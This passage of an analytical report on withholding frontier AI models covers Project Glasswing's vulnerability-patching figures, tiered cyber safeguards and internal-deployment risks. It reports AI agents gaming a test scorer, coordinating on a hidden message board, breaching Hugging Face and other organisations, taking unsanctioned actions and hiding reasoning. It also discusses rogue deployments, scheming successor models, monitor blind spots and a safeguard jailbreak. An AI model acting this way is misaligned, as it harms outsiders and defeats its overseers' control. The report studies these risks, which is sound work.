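| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws the model suspected were serious | 6,202 | |
| Flaws that specialists, mostly from outside firms, had checked | 1,752 | 28% of those suspected |
| Flaws they judged real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Flaws they judged both real and serious | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |
| Serious flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 | |
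| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 | 14% of those reported |

The 530 reported flaws include some that are not among the 1,094 confirmed ones, because some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send findings without waiting for a check. For those findings, Anthropic relied on the model's own severity rating. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

Six weeks into the project, maintainers had fixed about one in seven of the serious flaws they knew about, or roughly one in 80 of those the model had flagged. Anthropic gave three reasons. First, whoever finds a flaw conventionally waits 90 days before publishing it so that the maintainer can write a patch, and most of those periods had barely begun. Second, Anthropic was probably missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Third, maintainers had more reports than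 they could handle. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If users then need another 45 days to install the patch, roughly what the disclosure convention allows, the whole repair takes about two months. That would fit within even a short lead time if someone reports the flaw early. A flaw that spends five months in a queue may not be fixed before the lead time ends, however quickly the maintainer then acts. The two-week average may also be too low, because it presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed.

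The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the findings in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), but wrote that maintainers had fixed almost none of them, that something about the data was "fishy", and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

### Did the fixes arrive later?

The patched share rose only a little after the first 90-day periods ended in summer. If timing had been the main problem, it should have risen sharply.

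The later figures cover flaws of every severity, so they are not directly comparable with the 14%. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, of which maintainers had patched 97, or 6.1%, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list that quotes the company's public dashboard. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches, or 12.4% (Anthropic, 2026).

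The share had doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those roughly five months, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 650 a month, while maintainers patched about 100 a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The comparison is rough because the November count includes flaws found by other Claude models and Anthropic had stopped counting many duplicates, but these problems are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

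The queue before reporting was even longer. By November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 suspected flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers, leaving about 28,000 neither reviewed nor sent.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is even more critical of the record. VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws that attackers use, found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The ledger reveals details only after a flaw's disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap between 217 and the dashboard's 629. VulnCheck also seems to misread a jump in duplicates, from two to 1,670, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's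 own findings.

Of 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, it knew of only two that attackers had exploited. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed those flaws before attackers learned of them. Public catalogues mostly list flaws after a fix exists, so the figure is weak evidence about the thousands that still need one.

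Companies that fix their own code seem to have done better, at least at first. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security service patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Anthropic says this is because these companies were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

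The partners' totals are less encouraging. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that this figure came from 33 organisations and that, counting Anthropic's own scans, they had released over 9,300 patches for more than 135,000 flaws. That is about seven patches for every 100 flaws. One patch can fix several flaws, and many flaws are minor, so the partners could have fixed a much higher share of the dangerous ones, but outsiders can't calculate that share from these totals.

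On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the project had uncovered many flaws but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### False alarms

Soon after the launch, Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* said that nobody outside Anthropic could tell how often Mythos flagged sound code as flawed. Other researchers had found that AI systems that catch nearly every real bug also report convincing but false ones in patched code. False alarms matter for defenders' lead time because each one takes a skilled person away from a real flaw.

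According to Anthropic's May figures, specialists found that 90.6% of the serious-looking flaws they checked were real. But Echo, a software security company, warned that the checked cases were probably not a random sample, Help Net Security reports. If Anthropic sent the most promising cases for review first, a much smaller share of the rest could be real.

The severity ratings were less reliable. Of 27 published flaws listed in the standard public catalogue, the model had rated eight critical, but outside scoring confirmed only one of those ratings. For two of the downgraded flaws, the model had missed that an attacker would already need privileged access. A maintainer who followed the model's ranking would have fixed some less serious flaws before more serious ones.

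In October, Anthropic decided that human checking was holding the project back. It had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It therefore launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings directly to maintainers who sign up. Progress now depends on how quickly maintainers, rather than Anthropic, can work through the findings.

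How much delay helps defenders seems to depend on the project. Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports at once. Its maintainers confirmed five as security flaws, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as no bug at all, and one as completely wrong, because following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Eleven of the bugs still had no fix two weeks later.

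The scanner did very well if judged by the 41 of its 45 reports (91%) that identified a real problem, but badly if judged by the 11% that identified a security flaw. Anthropic's 90.6% is ambiguous in a similar but milder way, because it includes real flaws that maintainers may never fix, such as those in code an attacker can hardly reach.

Curl is a hard test, since experts have searched its code for decades and Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 findings low severity. Results on serious findings look better. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner. Anthropic said 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose code encrypts much of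 the internet's traffic, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those his team gets from people, and sometimes better.

### Who got no head start?

Schneier on Security's April essay also objected to what the project left out. Language models work best on software like the code in their training data, mostly popular open-source projects. They are probably weaker on industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banks' software. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing expertise and use the model to search for vulnerabilities in systems that no Glasswing partner had examined.

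The essay therefore asked for wider access for academics and specialists, not for general release. This is a serious objection to how Anthropic used the delay, but a weaker one to the delay itself, because immediate release would have given hospitals no head start. Anthropic has since widened access, as the essay wanted. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations on 2 June, and in October the company started a programme for operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. But that programme began six months after the first partners got the model, and much of the lead time may have gone by then.

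A third objection is that withholding Mythos delayed less than Anthropic suggested. The essay reports that Aisle, a security company, reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller and cheaper public models. Schneier wrote in June that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

How much Aisle's replication proves depends on how much help its models had. Finding a flaw in a short, preselected passage of code is far easier than finding it among millions of lines. The replication also concerned published examples, whereas the biggest measured difference between Mythos Preview and its predecessor was in building attacks. If a cheap public model can search an entire project as well as Mythos can, withholding Mythos did little to keep attackers from finding flaws. But the delay did keep a valuable capability from them if the public model can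 recognise a flaw only when shown where to look.

Stenberg offers some support for Aisle's side, at least by November. He writes that if curl had not asked Anthropic for a scan, someone else would probably have found the same problems, because many people now have capable models and the tools to run them. But the problems were minor.

### How long the lead lasts

A delay gives defenders less time if rivals are close behind. Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said that its own model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, was also too dangerous for general release, so Anthropic had little or no lead over its closest competitor. OpenAI restricted its model too, so attackers gained nothing directly. The time defenders had therefore depended on how soon any developer would offer the same ability without safeguards.

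Withholding a model gives defenders time until another developer releases an equivalent, and that developer is most likely to be one that makes open-weight models. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months. Counted from 7 April, that lag would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January 2027. Earlier measurements gave a shorter lag. The research group Epoch AI estimated about three months on average in October 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months that December. A three-month lag would have ended in early July, about when the first 90-day disclosure periods ran out.

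These figures mostly describe general ability, and the lag in cyberattack ability may differ. They are also averages, so competitors might take longer than usual to match Mythos Preview if it was far ahead of the trend. But they now know that such a model is possible and roughly what it can do, which makes it easier to decide where to invest.

Even the longest of these estimates is short compared with the time maintainers have taken to fix flaws. After almost seven months, they had patched about an eighth of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A patch also protects only those who install it, and it can show attackers where to find the flaw in copies that haven't been updated. Anthropic warned in May that the period in which people discover flaws quickly but patch them slowly brings new risks.

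The figures indicate that defenders could not fix every flaw within the lead time, but the delay may still have helped. Defenders can choose what to fix first, and the most dangerous flaws in the most common software may account for most of the expected harm. Anthropic reported that all three of the example flaws it described at launch, in OpenBSD, a video program and the Linux kernel, already had patches. Protecting the major browsers and operating systems could justify a delay even if thousands of smaller flaws remain.

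### Resilience instead of restriction

The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, concludes that governments and companies are misdirecting their effort. It argues that restricting access can only work briefly because open models will soon catch up, and that it takes money and time away from making society harder to attack. It recommends faster patching, more staff where reports are piling up, and systems that recognise intruders by their behaviour, even when the flaw they used is unknown. It points out that the US administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget while tightening control of models.

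The evidence supports the institute on the bottleneck. In a July survey by Echo of more than 80 senior US security leaders, 37% said the biggest barrier to safer software supply chains was detecting more flaws than they could fix. Only 11% planned to spend next on more detection. Another powerful bug-finding model does little for an organisation that already finds more flaws than it can fix, unless the model also writes patches that people can trust. Stenberg reports that some of Anthropic's proposed patches for curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

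The argument is weaker when it presents resilience and restriction as alternatives. Glasswing restricted a model to pay for resilience, and the institute gives no evidence that restricting Mythos took money from patching. Resilience also takes time to build, and restriction is meant to provide that time. The institute partly concedes this when it says a temporary restriction may have been right for a first-of-its-kind model.

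A sensible test would be whether repairs speed up while the developer waits. If maintainers are hiring people and fixing more flaws each month, another month of delay adds more safety than the last one did. If they are working at full capacity and the backlog keeps growing, the developer should move money from finding flaws to fixing them. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. But The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) notes that the money takes the form of credits, which do not pay for a volunteer's time.

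### One model with two levels of safeguards

Withholding a model because attackers could misuse one of its abilities also denies everyone else its other abilities. A developer can instead sell the model to the public with strong safeguards and give vetted users the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic began doing this for security professionals in spring 2026 with its Opus and Sonnet models.

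On 9 June Anthropic extended the approach to its strongest model, releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected users. According to the Stimson Center, Fable 5 is the Mythos model with extra layers of protection. If a request appears to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic initially told users when this happened, except in distillation cases, and began disclosing those too after researchers objected. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities.

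Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its general models block most cyber work because the same skills serve both attack and defence. In October, the company divided vetted access into three tiers. Defense Access is for people who investigate attacks or analyse flaws, and it is open to qualifying individuals. Red Team Access allows organisations to simulate attacks on systems they have permission to test. Specialized Access is for power grids, flight systems and similar targets. It has the fewest blocks, and Glasswing's existing members moved to it.

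Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 under three sets of safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Under each, the model made five attempts at each of ten multi-stage attack exercises. The public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. Under Defense Access, 46 were blocked and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, none were blocked and the model completed 34.

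Under the middle course, a biologist or a novelist can use most of what the new model offers, so society loses fewer benefits each month. In the earlier worked example, this would lower b, the loss from waiting, and make a long restriction easier to justify. The developer can also watch for misuse and close accounts, and defenders keep their head start on the most dangerous work.

Any customer can use the model that completed 34 of 50 attacks, and only the filters prevent customers from using it for such attacks. A filter that blocks 50 straightforward attempts may still fail against someone trying to trick it. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, Amazon told White House officials that it had found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards. The government's response led Anthropic to suspend both models.

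The filters also hinder honest users. Anthropic says it is still working to reduce how often they block people who are writing secure code. A volunteer who maintains an obscure but important program may not know that the vetting scheme exists, while an attacker has a strong incentive to look for a way to get access. Independent researchers cannot get Red Team Access, although some have the specialist knowledge that Schneier on Security's essay said the project lacked.

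A narrower arrangement reduces some of these risks. Since August, Anthropic has run Mythos 5 on business customers' code and given them the results without letting them use the model directly. Customers can't easily use the model for anything else, and they don't need to know how to operate it. But the results are still a list of weaknesses, which customers have to fix before anyone else finds them or steals the list.

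None of these arrangements has a stated end. As open-weight models improve, lifting a particular block adds less risk, and eventually the block hinders unvetted defenders more than attackers. Stenberg's experience suggests that this may already be true for finding minor flaws in well-known code, but it probably isn't yet true for building working attacks on well-defended systems. To lift each block at the right time, a developer would have to keep measuring both abilities separately in its competitors' models.

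## What stays dangerous when a model is kept inside the company

Filters and vetting control what customers can do with a model, so they have no effect on a model without customers. The developer still stores and tests such a model, and often uses it every day. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that the leading companies' safety policies paid too little attention to the period before release. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had also concentrated on tests shortly before release, so it was partly criticising its own work.

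METR thinks powerful AI resembles dangerous pathogens more than it resembles cars or toys. Manufacturers test cars and toys before selling them because the danger is mostly to the buyer. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens have to take precautions much earlier, since an accident or a theft can harm the public long before anyone has a product to sell. METR still considers testing before release necessary, because customers can misuse a model too.

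Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it. But someone could still steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, the model could do damage while the company trains or tests it, and a flawed model could help build its successor.

### Theft and misuse by insiders

If a thief copies a model's weights and publishes them, the model becomes open-weight without the company's consent. METR points out that the risk of theft makes training a model harder to reverse than using it. A company can end the risks of internal use by stopping its staff from using the model, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist.

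Withholding a model probably changes the risk of theft only a little, because a developer that sells access doesn't hand over the weights either, although it may have to keep copies in more data centres. A model that nobody knows about is a less obvious target, and METR grants that secrecy gives some protection. But secrecy also means that the company exposes the public to a risk without telling anyone.

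Insiders can misuse a model without stealing it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for the AI safety group Apollo Research, that staff may use a version of a model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers get. An employee who wanted to misuse it might not have to trick a filter. METR gives the example of image generators. Before a company adds refusals and watermarks, it may have a "helpful-only" version that produces a realistic picture of anything a user asks for. People who don't know that such a tool exists are easier to fool because they have less reason to be suspicious of photographs.

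At the extreme, a small group could use an internal model to seize power. Any estimate of how likely insiders are to misuse a model deliberately is mostly guesswork. The incidents that companies disclosed in summer 2026 involved models that went beyond their instructions, not employees who gave harmful ones.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

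About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from an investigation by METR and the research group Redwood Research, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI did offer to customers, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents obtained some private data and the passwords or keys to several of Hugging Face's systems.

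Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In their chains of thought, the reason they gave most often was that they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI found that they gained nothing by this. Most already had the answer they needed, and the scorer did not make the extra check they were trying to get past. Some agents read the message board and declined to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

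OpenAI was slow to notice. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during training, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw signs of both that month. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They accidentally wiped it when they rebuilt the affected software, then resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board. The main intrusion began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

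Customers would have used these models under tighter control. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests to find out what the models could do without them. When it repeated the exercise with the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. So the same model can be more dangerous inside a company than in its public product, at least in this respect. OpenAI would still have had to run similar tests before any release, so this result does not mean it should have released the model.

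OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This offers limited reassurance, because OpenAI improved its monitors partly by using what it learned from the incident. No outsider has confirmed the claim either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and Greenblatt adds that the effectiveness of the safeguards was not part of their review.

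Anthropic's tests harmed outsiders too. On 30 July it disclosed the three breaches it had found in its review of past evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches dated back to April and happened in tests Anthropic had set up incorrectly. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Since Opus 4.7 was already on general sale, the danger in testing a model comes from how the company runs the test, not from keeping the model from the public.

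Outside testers at the UK's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Two of the actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others involved Mythos 5. Comparing how prone the two models are to such behaviour would require knowing how many tests each took.

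These cases complicate the argument for waiting, because a developer that delays a release to test more will run more of the exercises in which these breaches happened. The extra tests make people safer only if the company can contain them. A law that required safety checks only before release would not have applied to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had no plan to release it.

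### What models could have got away with

A few months before the attack, METR tried to estimate how far a model could go inside a company without anyone noticing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March 2026, along with unpublished information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this danger a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs by itself without human knowledge or permission.

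METR asked whether the agents had the means to do harm, whether they might try, and whether the company's security and monitoring gave them an opportunity. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it robust, so a company that seriously looked for it could probably have shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become much harder to stop within months.

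The agents in the Hugging Face incident nearly fit METR's description. OpenAI had started the individual test runs but didn't know that the agents were working together or what they were working on. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and they kept working together through most of July. Once OpenAI noticed, it could stop the agents, which also fits METR's conclusion.

METR documented dozens of other such incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The true number could be higher, because the four companies could redact information about themselves. METR says it noted redactions only when it thought they mattered to its conclusions, and that it left out some unflattering claims it could not solidly defend or that had little bearing on the risk.

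### When a model helps build its successor

Shutting a model down does less good if it has already helped to train the next one.

Stix and colleagues worry most about a "scheming" model, one that secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. If such a model wrote much of the code for training its successor, produced some of the training data and helped design the safety tests, it could pass on its aims or leave a gap in the tests that let a similar flaw go unnoticed. If staff saw that the new model had passed its tests and used it for research too, the flaw could spread from one generation to the next without outsiders seeing any of the models.

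A model's flaw can be dangerous even when it isn't part of a plan. In a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common because cheating sometimes earned a reward. A model with that habit could produce research that only looks successful, and people or other models might build on the results before anyone checked them properly.

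How serious this is depends on how much research the models do. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At that level, the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with staff on more than 90% of the work, and Anthropic found no area in which it worked entirely by itself.

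Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The ratings may give Claude too much or too little credit. A constant bias would affect both the February and August figures, so it could not easily explain such a steep rise, but the 26% figure is only a rough estimate.

The same disclosure shows how little of this work people can watch directly. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Each week, another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts after the fact, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reached a human reviewer. Software may well be better than people at sifting such volumes, but if the monitors share a blind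 spot with the agents, few people are in a position to notice.

Anthropic also reported that in one week of July, about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed tracking figures of this kind because nobody knows whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, or whether oversight can keep pace with either. Anthropic's figures cover only one week at one company, which is too little data to tell.

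There is better evidence that automation has made Anthropic faster. METR studied the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training information, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated progress since October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to using AI in research, but was very unsure of that share.

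METR listed several reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve faster on these than on other tasks. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look fast. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment more than usual. METR found that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements.

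Outsiders could not have worked any of this out from public tests, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

### The case against delaying only the release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from AI Futures Notes, argues that delaying a model's release may be a mistake if its most dangerous use is inside the company. The post dates from summer 2026, when Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview. It draws on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a company's AI systems build their own misaligned successors.

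The author describes AI takeover as a simple cycle. A company uses a model internally to develop a more capable one, then releases the new model to the public. If the new model is able and inclined to take over, it does so. If not, the company uses it to build the next one. Although the takeover happens after a release, the new model got its aims during development, from research that the previous model carried out. The author argues that by the time a company is deciding whether to release a model that could take over, it is probably too late for safety checks to prevent it.

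The author gives four reasons why such a model might still get out of the company. It might appear safe in tests, it might outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, competition would press the company to sell something so useful, and the model might escape or someone might steal it. The author concedes that withholding the model helps somewhat, because a model needs to be more capable to take over from inside a company than after a release.

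The longer a company delays release, and the faster research moves, the further the public falls behind the company's internal models. If a company releases each model six months after finishing it, the public is six months behind. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, those six months would contain as much progress as more than 11 months did before. A company could therefore keep the same release schedule and still move further ahead of everyone else.

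The author argues that a wider gap between a company's internal models and its released ones leaves governments and the public with less idea of what is coming, forces safety researchers to study weaker models, and concentrates more power in one company. The author also thinks that giving access only to a limited group of partners, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, would miss most of the benefits of release.

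Release also makes it easier for people to misuse a model. The author's verdict on this depends on the period in question.

| Period | Does delaying release reduce catastrophic misuse? | Reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near term (weeks to months) | Yes | Attackers don't get the first models that could help them cause a catastrophe |
| Medium term | Unclear | Gradual release teaches society about the risks and equips more defenders, but also equips attackers |
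| Long term | Probably not, and delay may make things worse | The worst threats may come from technologies that future AI invents, so how well society handles the whole transition matters more than any particular defence |

The author adds that biological weapons may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that refusing dangerous biology requests hinders defenders less than refusing dangerous cyber requests. The best way to prevent misuse might even be to ensure that defenders always have much better models than attackers. This would be expensive and take great discipline. If a company lost patience and suddenly released a far stronger model, society would be less prepared than if public models had improved steadily.

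Another objection to release is that it speeds up rivals, which the author considers "plausibly the biggest downside". Competitors can distil a public model or use it to automate their own research. Dangerous systems then arrive sooner, and the leading company loses some of the advantage it might have used to work on safety. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this, and suggests that developers could block the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

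Such a block would slow rivals, but it would also preserve part of the gap the author wants to close. The public would get a model that was good at most things, but only the company would have one that could build its successor. This is an awkward compromise, since the argument is mainly about what happens when a model does AI research.

The argument for release is also weaker if the public can learn about internal models in other ways. Much of the alarm about AI in autumn 2026 followed the disclosure of what an unreleased model had done to Hugging Face. People did not need to use that model to understand that it was dangerous. But many people still find a demonstration more convincing than a company's report, and a company may not disclose the next incident as fully.

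The author suggests that a company should release each model that can do most or all of AI research before using it to build the next, but does not recommend releasing everything at once. If a model is too dangerous to release, the company shouldn't use it for research either, and perhaps shouldn't have trained it. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for such research moves slightly in this direction, though it does not require a release first. The author also admits that delaying release could be a useful step towards delaying development, that internal use might help a company judge whether a model is safe, and that the whole argument might be wrong.

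### Models that nobody plans to sell

The gap could widen even without a safety delay, because a company may not want to sell its best model. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased system, Model 2, and said it had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, and that staff used both "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data.

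Model 2 shows that a company can depend on a model every day without ever having to decide whether to release it. It is not evidence that Anthropic was hiding a breakthrough. Anthropic had disclosed the model voluntarily, and it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell. It described the improvement as noticeable but smaller than the earlier jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

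In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in its models. A developer in that position may know that the new model is better without knowing how much more dangerous it is.

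For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models that can do AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or other circumstances.

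The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a company would not want to help its competitors. Ten participants mentioned computing power, since chips used to serve customers are unavailable for research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Six participants mentioned security, including the danger of distillation.

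Those who expected companies to release their models mostly gave financial reasons. Ten participants thought companies would need products to bring in revenue and satisfy investors. "Holding a model back is expensive," said one, a startup founder. A company could hold back a large model and still earn revenue by selling a smaller one distilled from it.

The interviews are more useful for the reasons participants gave than for the percentages. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. The researchers found people through literature searches on self-improving AI and through recommendations, so those who already took the idea seriously were probably overrepresented. The interviews also predate Mythos Preview.

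Stix and colleagues foresaw similar incentives in April 2025. They warned that the leading company could use its models to extend its lead, and might then offer the public less. They thought some of the most capable systems could only ever be used inside the company.

### What employees told Axios

By November 2026, keeping the best models inside the company had become a serious option for safety reasons too. In an article of 24 November, Mills described a debate in which one option was to reserve all future frontier models for internal use. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem of controlling the models. Others were not convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

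Another possibility was to keep the models inside the company but sell some of their capabilities through products for business, science and mathematics. Selling narrow products would limit misuse by customers and bring in money, but staff would still be running the full model, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that researchers saw risks even in internal testing and use. Selling these products would also weaken the commercial pressure to release the model, which the interviewed researchers thought was the main thing that would keep the gap from growing.

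OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Only Anthropic's spokesperson dealt directly with the risks that remain when a company withholds a model, saying that the company's responsibility began in training and covered how it used its own models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to its delay of pretraining.

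Mills describes the article's sources as people familiar with the debates, some of them outside the companies, but does not say how many worked at each company. "Many employees" could mean a large share of the staff or a few dozen people in safety teams, who would be more likely than their colleagues to worry about this and talk to a reporter. The article reports a claim that some models hid their reasoning, but does not identify the models or publish test results. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that it also gives no response from executives to the accusation that they would put profits before safety.

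Still, parts of the account agree with what the companies have published. OpenAI has described an internal model that escaped its test environment, and Anthropic has said its tests no longer measure its newest models well. The claims about deceptive reasoning in the latest models are harder to assess because the companies hold the evidence. Greg Casar, the congressman behind the bill to ban uncontrollable AI, responded to the article by saying Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly.

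## Economic power from exclusive access

A company that keeps its best model from the public can still profit from it. It can use the model in its own work, choose which other firms get it first, set the terms of access, and refuse it to competitors. By late 2026 Anthropic had done all four. There is good evidence that leading developers have and use these powers, but the claim that this gives them a lasting advantage over other firms is still mostly a prediction.

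### Choosing the first customers

In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its 11 named partners included three cloud companies that also sell access to Claude (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and three companies that sell security products (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others were Apple, Broadcom, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase.

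Being an existing customer does not explain why JPMorganChase got access, because Goldman Sachs and Citi also used Claude, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic did not name the 40 or more other organisations that got access at the same time, so they may include other banks.

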